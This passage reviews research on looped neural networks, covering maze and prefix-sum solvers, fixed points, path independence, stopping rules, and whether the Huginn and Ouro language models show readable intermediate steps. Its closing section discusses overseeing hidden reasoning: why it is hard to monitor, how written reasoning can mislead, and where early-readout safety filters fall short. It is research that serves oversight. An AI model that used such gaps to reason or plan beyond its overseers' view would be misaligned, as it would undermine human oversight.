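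Replacing the state with one from another maze is a harsher test because the new state describes a complete solution to the wrong problem. After the swap, the recall networks needed more iterations to solve the maze in their input than they would have needed from a fresh start. The recalled input therefore determines which maze the network solves, while the work stored in the state can speed up or delay the solution. The progressive loss reduces the effect of all three kinds of damage, which is unsurprising because it trains the block to continue from a wide range of partly finished states.

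### The best maze network keeps moving

The change between successive states can shrink without reaching zero. Knutson and colleagues ran PI-Net and DT-Net (the best of the 2022 maze networks) for 3,400 iterations on mazes without loops and examined the last 400 states. In many DT-Net runs, the distance between successive states levelled off at a constant above zero because the state alternated between two points.

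To count such patterns automatically, the researchers used topological data analysis, which describes the shape of a set of points. The method treats each state as a point and draws a ball around it. As the balls grow, nearby ones merge into clusters, and points arranged in a ring leave a hole in the middle. The researchers counted only the clusters and holes that lasted over a wide range of ball sizes, which excluded small accidental gaps. A fixed point gives one cluster and no holes, alternation between two states gives two clusters and no holes, and jumping between two rings gives two clusters and two holes.

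The table gives the number of mazes out of 100 that showed each pattern:

| Network and pattern | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 | 29 × 29 | 39 × 39 | 49 × 49 | 59 × 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Net, fixed point | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DT-Net, one loop | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DT-Net, two states | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| DT-Net, two clusters and one loop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DT-Net, two loops | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
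| PI-Net, fixed point | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Reaching a fixed point is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving a maze. DT-Net almost never reached one on the larger mazes, yet it solved every maze in the size test. PI-Net always reached one, including on 69 × 69 mazes, but it made errors at that size.

The alternation does not change the answer because many different states produce the same one. In the 2022 maze design, the output head reduces 128 numbers per pixel to two, and the answer depends only on which is larger. The network is trained on its answers, so training does not favor one of these states over another.

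Knutson and colleagues report no correlation between these patterns and accuracy, but DT-Net solved all its mazes, so its results couldn't have shown one. The comparison with PI-Net is also confounded, because PI-Net's solver looks for a fixed point while DT-Net repeats its block. The result still rules out the claim that these networks succeed because they reach fixed points. Cyclic states also occur in large looped language models, according to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

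### Does the starting state matter?

Perhaps the network doesn't have to stop changing, as long as it approaches the same fixed point or limit cycle from any starting state. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call this property path independence in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*.

For example, repeatedly replacing x with (x + 1)/2 is path-independent. Starting from 0 gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and starting from 9 gives 5, 3 and 2. Both sequences approach 1. Repeatedly replacing x with x + 1 is not path-independent, because the result depends on the starting number and the number of steps. A path-independent network also needs recall. Without it, the problem appears only in the starting state, so every problem would lead to the same result.

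To measure path independence, the researchers solved a batch of problems, exchanged the final states between problems, and ran the network again from there. The score is the average cosine similarity between the old and new final states, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. They then searched for starting states that would push the score as low as possible. These results are for 13 × 13 mazes and 64-bit prefix sums:

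| Network | Score | Accuracy | Score after search | Accuracy after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path-dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes, path-independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Prefix sums, path-dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Prefix sums, path-independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

Training experiments suggest that path independence helps improve accuracy. Anil and colleagues raised both path-independence scores and accuracy by retraining 12 prefix-sum networks with random starting states for half of the examples, and lowered both by penalizing the networks for reaching similar states from different starts. Some very shallow networks were far from settling during training and inaccurate at their training depth, but solved the task perfectly when run for many more iterations. Another network ended in a limit cycle on mazes and still solved 99.98% of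 them.

A network can also reach the same wrong answer from every starting point. Zhang and colleagues compared the path-independence score with accuracy on longer inputs in 16 training runs per task. The rank correlation was weakly positive on S₄ (0.31) and parity (0.21) and negative on A₅ (−0.66), and the score was never the best predictor. The A₅ result isn't a fair test of path independence, because the hypothesis concerns only networks that fit their training data, and many A₅ runs never learned the task.

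*Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) reports that hard problems produce fractal basins in several recent puzzle models. A basin is the set of starting states that lead to the same outcome. When its boundary is fractal, a tiny change to a starting state near the boundary can change the model's answer.

### A network that has to settle

Bear and colleagues designed a deep thinking network that is guaranteed to converge. For any problem x, its block G brings every pair of states closer together:

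‖G(φ, x) − G(φ′, x)‖ ≤ K‖φ − φ′‖, with K < 1

This inequality is a Lipschitz constraint with constant K. After t iterations, the distance between two runs on the same problem is at most Kᵗ times the initial distance, so every run approaches the same fixed point. The network can't alternate between two states, because the block would then swap them and leave the distance between them unchanged.

In the 2022 design, most of the trained convolutions could enlarge a signal, which allowed the state to grow from one iteration to the next. The new design divides each convolution's weights by slightly more than the largest factor by which it can stretch a signal. Ordinary skip connections, which compute φ + B(φ) for a group of layers B, can also enlarge the difference between two states, so Bear and colleagues replaced them with the weighted average (1 − γ)φ + γB(φ). The recalled problem needs no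 limit because it adds the same amount to both states and cancels out of their difference.

K has to stay close to 1, because a network that settles too quickly would lose information it needs for large problems. Convolutions move information a short distance at a time, so a distant input takes many iterations to arrive, and each iteration multiplies its effect by at most K. After 100 iterations, at most 37% of the effect remains if K is 0.99, and at most 0.003% if K is 0.9.

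The constraint made training far more reliable in small networks. With 32 channels, 28 of 30 training runs exceeded 90% accuracy on 512-bit prefix sums, compared with 2 of 30 for Bansal and colleagues' 2022 design. Their original networks had 400 channels, so this doesn't mean that the design usually fails at its intended size.

The new networks are guaranteed to converge, but not necessarily to the correct answer. When Bear and colleagues trained them on 9 × 9 mazes, many learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so the reported experiments use 17 × 17 training mazes. On chess, the new design performed about as well as the old one and seemed to have the same performance limit.

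### Why late iterations reveal little about the method

In many studies, researchers test whether a network still works when they skip an iteration, or whether successive iterations do similar things. Zhang and colleagues prove that these tests are uninformative once the state has stopped changing.

Let G be one iteration on a fixed problem. Suppose the state reaches h* at iteration τ*, and G(h*) = h*. The proof is short:

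1. Applying G to h* any number of times gives h*. Skipping some of the remaining iterations therefore leaves the final state and the answer unchanged.
2. Every later iteration receives the same state. Its attention patterns, its features and its response to small changes in the state must also be the same.
3. Neither fact depends on the states before τ*, so they place no limits on how the network reached h*.

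Suppose one network solves a string from left to right in 20 iterations, and another finds every bit in the third iteration. If both run for 40 iterations and stay at a fixed point once they have found the answer, skipping iteration 30 will have no effect on either.

The argument also holds approximately when the state is still changing slightly. If each remaining iteration moves the state by at most ε, and the block multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L < 1, skipping some of those iterations changes the final state by at most ε/(1 − L). In a two-state cycle, skipping two iterations has no effect because they would return the network to the same state. Skipping one leaves the network in the other state, which matters only if the two states give different answers.

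In the pilot study on parity and carrying, the accuracy of 64 small transformers on longer inputs varied from 10% to 95% even among models with the same training recipe. Neither skipping an iteration nor comparing successive iterations could explain this variation. Successive iterations responded to small changes in very similar ways in every model, with similarity scores between 0.85 and 0.99. None of the similarity measures had a rank correlation stronger than 0.32 with accuracy on longer inputs.

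In all 64 models, the state changed by less than 1% per iteration over the last third of the run. Zhang and colleagues caution that these small changes don't prove that a model has reached a fixed point, so the proposition is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for the results. Late measurements can also be useful when some models have failed to learn. On A₅, the similarity of successive states helped distinguish runs that were still computing from runs that had collapsed early.

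The useful images of intermediate answers are the ones from before the answer settles, which is why the convergence time τ(n, i) records when each position reaches its final value. A long row of identical correct images shows that the answer holds, but not whether the underlying state is fixed or cycling, or which method produced the answer.

### Choosing when to stop

The choice of stopping point can change the solution, as *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) notes. Bansal and colleagues recommend simply choosing a large number of iterations in advance. This works for networks that hold their answers, but recall alone doesn't ensure that they will. Zhang and colleagues found severe overthinking in looped transformers with recall. The table gives the share of correct positions on 32-symbol inputs:

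| Task and training budget | 8 iterations | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄, logarithmic | 69% | 97% | 91% | 85% | 78% |
| A₅, retrained with a logarithmic budget | 61% | 76% | 52% | 26% | 13% |
| Z₆₀, logarithmic | 75% | 74% | 45% | 12% | 5% |
| S₅, one iteration per symbol | 26% | 51% | 78% | 99% | – |

The logarithmic budget allows about 8 iterations for 32 symbols, so the S₄ and Z₆₀ models had little or no training at iteration 24 or later. The A₅ model had first trained with up to 32 iterations, but retraining with the smaller budget still left it working well over only a narrow range of iterations. The S₅ model had a budget of 32 and was still improving at iteration 32.

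HRM also uses recall, but it often loses correct answers to very easy Sudokus, though not to hard ones. Ren and Liu attribute this to training on hard puzzles alone, which gave the model few nearly finished grids to learn from until late in training.

Another option is to stop when the state has almost stopped changing, as the model in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) does. In experiments with this model, *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* set the threshold at a relative change of 0.02 for Sudoku (with a limit of 1,000 iterations) and 0.1 for mazes (with a limit of 100). The rule gives harder problems more time. But a strict threshold would never stop DT-Net while it alternates between two distinct states, and any such threshold can stop a model at a wrong fixed point.

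A state that converges may keep moving long after the answer is ready. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) studied oscillations that shrink near a solution, with each iteration multiplying their size by r. Shrinking an oscillation to a thousandth of its original size takes about 66 iterations if r is 0.9, but almost 690 if r is 0.99. When they removed the oscillating part of the state near the solution and let the network continue normally, it settled sooner and gave the same answer. But suppressing the oscillation before the output had stabilized reduced accuracy, so oscillation can be useful earlier in the run.

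A stopping rule that watches the readout instead of the state isn't delayed by state changes that don't affect the readout. But the readout can also stop changing before the computation is finished, as it did in the 2021 chess network, so the rule needs a minimum running time. When the frontier moves at a known speed, that minimum can be calculated from the input length.

For mazes and Sudokus, a program can check whether the proposed answer obeys the rules and continue the run if it doesn't. For other tasks, it can run the network again from a different starting state and compare the final states. Anil and colleagues found that prefix-sum answers were more likely to be correct when the two final states were similar. This comparison needs no answer key, but it can't detect an error that the network makes from every starting state.

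## Do large language models that reason by looping show the same readable steps?

A looped language model runs a full set of iterations to predict each token, a word or word fragment. Unlike with a string of bits or a graph walk, nobody can list in advance the intermediate states it should pass through. Researchers have looked for readable steps mainly in two openly available models, Huginn and Ouro. They have found regular patterns in the hidden states, but little sign of intermediate results appearing one after another unless they trained the model to show them.

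### Huginn and Ouro

Huginn-3.5B, presented in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), is based directly on the deep thinking networks. It has two layers that encode the text (the prelude), a repeating block of four layers, and two layers that turn the final state into a prediction (the coda). The state starts as random noise, and the block receives the encoded text again at every iteration, a design called recall.

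During training, the number of iterations varies randomly, averaging about 32, with occasional much longer runs. The loss depends only on the output after the last iteration, and gradients flow back through only the last eight iterations. This resembles the progressive loss.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights. Ouro loops all its layers and has no recall. Training began with eight iterations but became unstable, so they reduced the number to four.

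| | Huginn-3.5B | Ouro 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers before, in and after the block | 2, 4, 2 | 0, 24, 0 |
| Usual number of iterations | 32 | 4 |
| Effective depth | 132 | 96 |
| Recall | Yes | No |
| Iterations graded in training | The last | All |
| Training text | 0.8 trillion tokens | 7.7 trillion tokens |

Ouro also has an exit gate, a small component that estimates after each iteration whether to stop. If p(t) is the probability of stopping after iteration t, and ℓₜ is the error of the next-token prediction at that point, the training loss for one token is

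Σₜ p(t) ℓₜ − β H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is larger when they are more evenly spread, and β is a small positive weight. Without the second term, training would gradually shift all the probability to the last iteration. The first term trains the output head on the state after every iteration, so Ouro's early readouts should at least make sense. But the target is the same next token after every iteration, so the loss rewards an early guess at the final answer and doesn't reward showing an intermediate result.

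Both models need multiple iterations to perform well. On GSM8K's grade-school maths word problems, Huginn solved none with one iteration and 34.8% with 32 when it could write out its reasoning. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that passes through the block only once. After 180 billion training tokens each, that version solved 1.8% of the problems and the looped model solved 9.0%. The looped model was also much deeper, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of looping from that of depth.

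However, a looped design doesn't force a model to use its loop. In one of Huginn's failed training runs, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, and its predictions were as good after 1 iteration as after 32.

Ouro does best near the number of iterations it had in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the smaller base model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and for the larger model on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science problems, after further training to write out its reasoning:

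| Iterations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| 2.6B, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |

The second row is a clear case of overthinking. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern as typical of looped language models, in which performance peaks at a certain iteration and then drops sharply.

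### Orbits in the hidden state

Geiping and colleagues tracked Huginn's state at individual tokens and compared it with the state after 128 iterations. At many tokens the state settled, but how quickly depended on the context. It settled especially slowly at the key words of a harmful question.

They then plotted the states along the six directions in which they varied most. At some tokens, such as the "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette, the state moved in a loop, which they call an orbit. Other researchers had found periodic patterns in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic, and Geiping and colleagues suggest that the orbits could serve a similar purpose. But they also saw orbits at words such as "makes" and "thinks". At the word "wrong", the state drifted steadily in one direction, which the model could use to count its iterations.

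These were selected examples, and Geiping and colleagues didn't test whether the orbits affect the answer. The maze network DT-Net also kept cycling while its answers stayed the same, so a changing state doesn't necessarily help produce the answer.

Orbits are also very rare. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues searched for them automatically at every token of the GSM8K test questions. With the long introductory instructions that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots, 0.13% of tokens showed an orbit, and 2.5% of questions contained at least one. Without instructions, the share of tokens fell to 0.01%. The figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but orbits were rare under every setting they tried. Since these questions are full of numbers, orbits can't be Huginn's usual way of handling numbers.

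The number of iterations Huginn needs doesn't obviously track steps of reasoning either. Geiping and colleagues let the model stop once another iteration barely changed its prediction. It took about 3.5 more iterations per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. These averages include every token in a reply, and most tokens require no calculation, so we can learn little from them about any particular calculation.

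### Looking for an intermediate result

A more direct test is to give Huginn a calculation with a known intermediate result and look for that result in its state. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used questions with three one-digit numbers and two operations, such as (9 + 8) × 2. They told the model to give only the final answer, so any intermediate work had to happen internally. With 16 iterations, it answered 19% of the 2,000 questions correctly.

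They decoded the state after every layer with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first runs the state through Huginn's two coda layers. The two methods gave very different results, as in these examples of the five highest-scoring tokens:

| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First layer of the block | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
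| Fourth layer of the block | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The coda normally receives only the fourth layer's output, so it isn't surprising that it decodes other layers badly. The coda lens after the fourth layer is the closest equivalent to the small networks' readouts, because it gives the answer Huginn would have produced if it had stopped there. The contrast between the fourth layer and the others repeats at every iteration. States from the same layer seem to keep a common format across iterations, while the format changes from layer to layer within an iteration.

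To look for steps, Lu and colleagues selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. They ranked all tokens by score after each iteration, using the layer that each lens decoded best. If the model first computed 6 and then used it to compute 7, 6 should approach the top of the ranking before 7 does.

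Instead, both digits rose quickly in the first few iterations, and the final result generally ranked above the intermediate one. In most examples, the order reversed around iteration 6. Lu and colleagues suggest the model could be re-evaluating its answer at that point, but they didn't investigate further.

This is evidence against Huginn performing one operation per iteration, but it doesn't rule out a faster calculation. Kohli and colleagues' small models, which had four-layer blocks like Huginn's, learned to follow about two stored facts per iteration. If Huginn can perform two operations in one iteration, a readout once per iteration could miss the intermediate result. Longer calculations would be a better test, but Huginn already fails most questions with two operations.

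Additional iterations also did little for harder problems. The table gives Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K when it had to answer immediately:

| Iterations | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.1% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

The hidden iterations don't replace written reasoning steps. At 256 iterations, the model has an effective depth of 1,028 layers but does no better than at 32. When it could write out its reasoning, it solved 24.9% of problems under strict scoring and 38.1% under more lenient scoring.

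Lu and colleagues leave open the possibility of hidden step-by-step reasoning, which may be too subtle or too spread out for these two lenses to detect. They recommend activation patching as a next step.

### Why might Huginn differ from the small models?

Sesodia and colleagues, who found a staircase of intermediate nodes in small looped transformers, offer several explanations for Lu and colleagues' result. They haven't tested any of these explanations on Huginn, but work on small models is relevant to some of them.

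Lu and colleagues trained no probes on Huginn. In the graph-walk models, probes often found intermediate nodes that the output head didn't show, and a similar gap in Huginn would hide intermediate results from both lenses. Blayney and colleagues trained probes on Huginn to predict the final answers to multiple-choice science questions. The probes' predictions improved greatly over the first ten or so iterations and then levelled off. This suggests that the iterations gradually improve the model's representation of a question and its possible answers, but it doesn't reveal separate steps.

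Another possible cause is Huginn's training, which used random iteration counts and passed gradients through only the last eight iterations. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bansal and colleagues also trained their maze networks with random iteration counts and gradients through only some of the iterations, and a network of the same design still produced readouts that resembled dead-end filling. Massoli and colleagues found intermediate entities in the expected order in a small transformer trained with a varying number of iterations.

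Training with random iteration counts could still make the steps harder to see. Training may stop Huginn after only a few iterations, which rewards reaching a good answer early. Small models trained on prefix products adjust their speed to the number of iterations available, and Huginn might similarly learn to do most of its work in the first few. Lu and colleagues' rankings did change fastest in those iterations, but nobody has trained a version of Huginn with a fixed count for comparison.

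Ordinary text also lacks two features of the graph-walk task. Every step of a walk has one correct node, and training includes walks of every length, so the node after three hops is also the final answer to a three-hop question. The output head therefore learns to produce nodes that are intermediate steps in longer walks. Ordinary text contains some questions whose answers are steps toward answering longer ones, but not a systematic series of them. Sesodia and colleagues don't claim that their staircase would form without these conditions.

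### Each iteration resembles a whole network

Blayney and colleagues looked for patterns that can be found without knowing the right intermediate result. Besides Huginn and Ouro, they studied the looped language model Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model. They ran each model for 128 iterations on 256 GSM8K problems and compared the state after every layer with that layer's state in the last iteration.

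Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama soon settled into a repeating cycle. Each layer's output stopped changing from one iteration to the next, although different layers settled on different outputs. This follows from the whole block reaching a fixed point. For example, if the block has two layers, A and B, and x is a fixed point, then B(A(x)) = x. Layer A turns x into some state y, and layer B turns y back into x, so each layer gives the same output in every iteration. Such a cycle fits the regular ups and downs that Lu and colleagues saw when they decoded Huginn layer by layer.

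Ouro was the exception because its state kept drifting, although its attention patterns changed little over the first eight iterations. In tests, untrained networks usually settled if they had recall and never did without it, which fits Labovich's theory. But Ouro's arrangement of normalization layers was unstable even with recall.

An ordinary transformer tends to mix information between tokens in some layers, hold the most useful summary of the text in the middle layers, and refine its prediction of the next token in the last layers. Blayney and colleagues measured mixing by how widely each layer spreads its attention over the preceding tokens. In most of the looped models, every iteration repeated the pattern that an ordinary model shows once over its full depth. Ouro's pattern resembled Llama's, although Ouro learned it from scratch. The converted Llama kept the original model's pattern,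 with the middle part repeating in the loop.

Huginn also repeated its own pattern, but that pattern didn't match any ordinary model Blayney and colleagues knew of. They attribute the mismatch to Huginn's normalization after every layer, which suppresses the very large internal values that normally produce these stages.

The repeated stages affect where in an iteration a readout works. Ouro has no separate coda, so the last layers of its block must prepare the state for the output head. In later iterations, the first layers of the block undo this preparation, and logit-lens accuracy falls, then recovers towards the end of the iteration. A readout from the middle of an iteration could therefore be inaccurate only because the model has changed the format of its state.

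These findings don't show whether an iteration carries out a step of an algorithm. A block can go through the same stages each time while working on different content, just as the small graph-walk models can use the same layers to look up a different link each time. The mixing measure describes how widely attention spreads, so it would be the same whether a layer looked up the right fact or the wrong one. As in the small networks, however, any sequence of steps has to occur before the state settles.

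Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà reported another regular pattern in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (2025). Sesodia and colleagues summarize it as looped models refining their states in small steps alongside a larger drift. The models contained several looped blocks of one or two layers each, so the result may not carry over to Huginn or Ouro. Many kinds of computation could also produce small steps, since changing one digit may require only a small change to the state.

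### Redirecting Ouro's attention

Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that a looped language model can follow a chain of facts internally. They asked Ouro 2.6B who held a letter after a given number of transfers, based on sentences about people passing letters to one another. They first fine-tuned the model on this task, with one to four transfers and four iterations.

The fine-tuned model answered none of the 256 eight-transfer test questions correctly. Wu and colleagues then froze it and trained a linear layer that changes its state before the second, third and fourth iterations, as they had done for their small graph-walk models. They trained this layer on questions with up to eight transfers. With it, the frozen model answered 251 of the 256 correctly.

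The next experiment ran the model without the linear layer and copied in only the attention patterns of 16 selected heads from the fourth iteration of the successful run. The model answered 248 of the 256 questions correctly. Copying the patterns from the run without the layer into the successful run reduced the successful run's score to zero. The model also scored zero with patterns from the wrong iteration, patterns from an unrelated set of transfers, or patterns from a comparison set of heads.

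Wu and colleagues also repeated their graph-walk test, which separates the positions a head attends to from the information it retrieves there. When they copied only the attention patterns from one story into another, the model named the person given by the matching transfer in the second story in 71.1% of cases. When they copied the heads' complete output, the model gave the first story's answer in 93.8% of cases.

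So attention in the last iteration selects the fact that determines the answer. The patches affected only the fourth iteration, so they don't establish that the earlier iterations passed through the previous holders one by one. The model was also specially trained for the task, and the patterns came from a run with an added layer trained on eight transfers. An unmodified Ouro may handle such questions differently.

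A further experiment shows how much visible steps depend on training. Wu and colleagues gave Ouro lists of words and asked it to repeatedly remove the leftmost pair of neighbouring opposites. In the list "hot, up, down, cold", removing "up, down" makes "hot" and "cold" neighbours, so they can be removed next. They fine-tuned one model to name the current pair after every iteration, and another to name only the pair removed at a requested step.

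The step-by-step model's readouts advanced by exactly one removal per iteration. Those of the model with final-answer training did not, and that model gave the right final answer to 255 of 256 questions after the third iteration. Wu and colleagues then froze both models and trained a linear layer for each on questions with one to eight removals. On questions with five to eight removals, the model with final-answer training reached 98.0% accuracy and the step-by-step model only 7.8%. The small graph-walk models showed a similar trade-off. Training can make a language model's iterations readable, but at least on this task it also made them harder to adapt to longer problems.

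### Could readouts help people oversee hidden reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check it for signs of errors or harmful plans. Blayney and colleagues warn that moving this reasoning into hidden states would make it harder to interpret and control. They call for more research on keeping that control before anyone deploys such systems at scale.

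Looping could make some hidden reasoning visible, because a looped model can produce an answer after every iteration, while an ordinary model has no natural points at which to stop and decode one. Zhu and colleagues make this case for Ouro, arguing that because training scores the output of every iteration, each output faithfully reflects what the model represents at that point.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora, asking the model whether both questions in a pair meant the same thing. The answers after the second and third iterations agreed on 551 pairs, and those after the second and fourth agreed on only 361. Linear probes on the state at the end of one iteration did not reliably predict the answer after the next. They conclude that later iterations do substantive computation and can revise an earlier decision.

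For comparison, the researchers examined Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that writes out its reasoning. A linear probe could predict its final answer with a score of 0.99 out of 1. They take this as a sign that the written reasoning had almost no effect on the decision. Written reasoning can therefore mislead too, which weakens the case for treating it as the safe alternative.

But a changing answer is only indirect evidence of reasoning. If the answers at both iterations were limited to yes and no, 36% agreement is lower than the 50% expected from two fair coin tosses. The model may produce one label more often at the second iteration and the other more often at the fourth, which would change many answers without any careful comparison of the questions. Zhu and colleagues didn't alter the hidden states in this test, so we can't tell from it which changes came from useful intermediate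 work.

They also propose using early readouts for safety checks. The model would draft several tokens with fewer iterations, and a filter would examine the draft before the user saw anything. The full number of iterations would then confirm or reject each token. They argue that early predictions are close enough to the final ones to stand in for them. On the Quora questions, however, the second iteration poorly predicted the fourth. Drafts of ordinary text may match the final output much better, since many words are easy to predict, but the agreement would need to be measured on the harmful requests that the filter is meant to catch.

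On a set of 330 harmful requests, Ouro's responses became safer as the number of iterations increased, even beyond the four used in training. Early drafts would look worse than final responses on average, so the filter might raise false alarms. A harmless draft could still precede a harmful response in some cases. Even a perfect filter would examine only the next few words, which might not reveal a harmful plan.

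On the sceptical view, small networks were readable because of their tasks and training. A prefix-sum network has an output for every bit and a maze network has one for every pixel, so their outputs can show a partial answer. A language model's output head scores only the next token. It could show the name of an intermediate person or number, but it has no obvious way to show a plan, a comparison or several possibilities at once.

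Geiping and colleagues hope that looped models will learn reasoning that is hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking and physical intuition. They also suggest that a model could explore several directions at once. If they are right, the most useful hidden reasoning may also be the hardest to translate into words.

Training on every iteration doesn't necessarily make the steps readable, because the target matters too. When Massoli and colleagues graded small models on the final answer after every iteration, almost all of the answer became readable after the first iteration. Ouro is also trained to predict the same token at every iteration. Repeating the target favours early final answers over visible steps. Wu and colleagues obtained visible steps by giving each iteration its own target, but that requires knowing the right steps in advance, which is rarely possible for the reasoning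 people most want to oversee.

The evidence so far fits the sceptical view better, but it is limited. The main negative result comes from one model, two lenses and 67 short calculations. In small networks, probes and patching have revealed much more than readouts, and researchers could use them to look for intermediate results in Huginn and Ouro without retraining either model. But researchers must choose in advance what a probe looks for, so probes would be more useful for checking a known calculation than for discovering an unexpected plan.

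The problem is limited for now because these models still do poorly without written reasoning. Huginn solves about 5% of GSM8K problems without it and several times as many with it, so most of its success on them still depends on text that people can read. That could change with further training. Geiping and colleagues suggest future work on teaching the loop to do the reasoning that is now written out, and a model that learned to do this well would no longer need to write the steps down.
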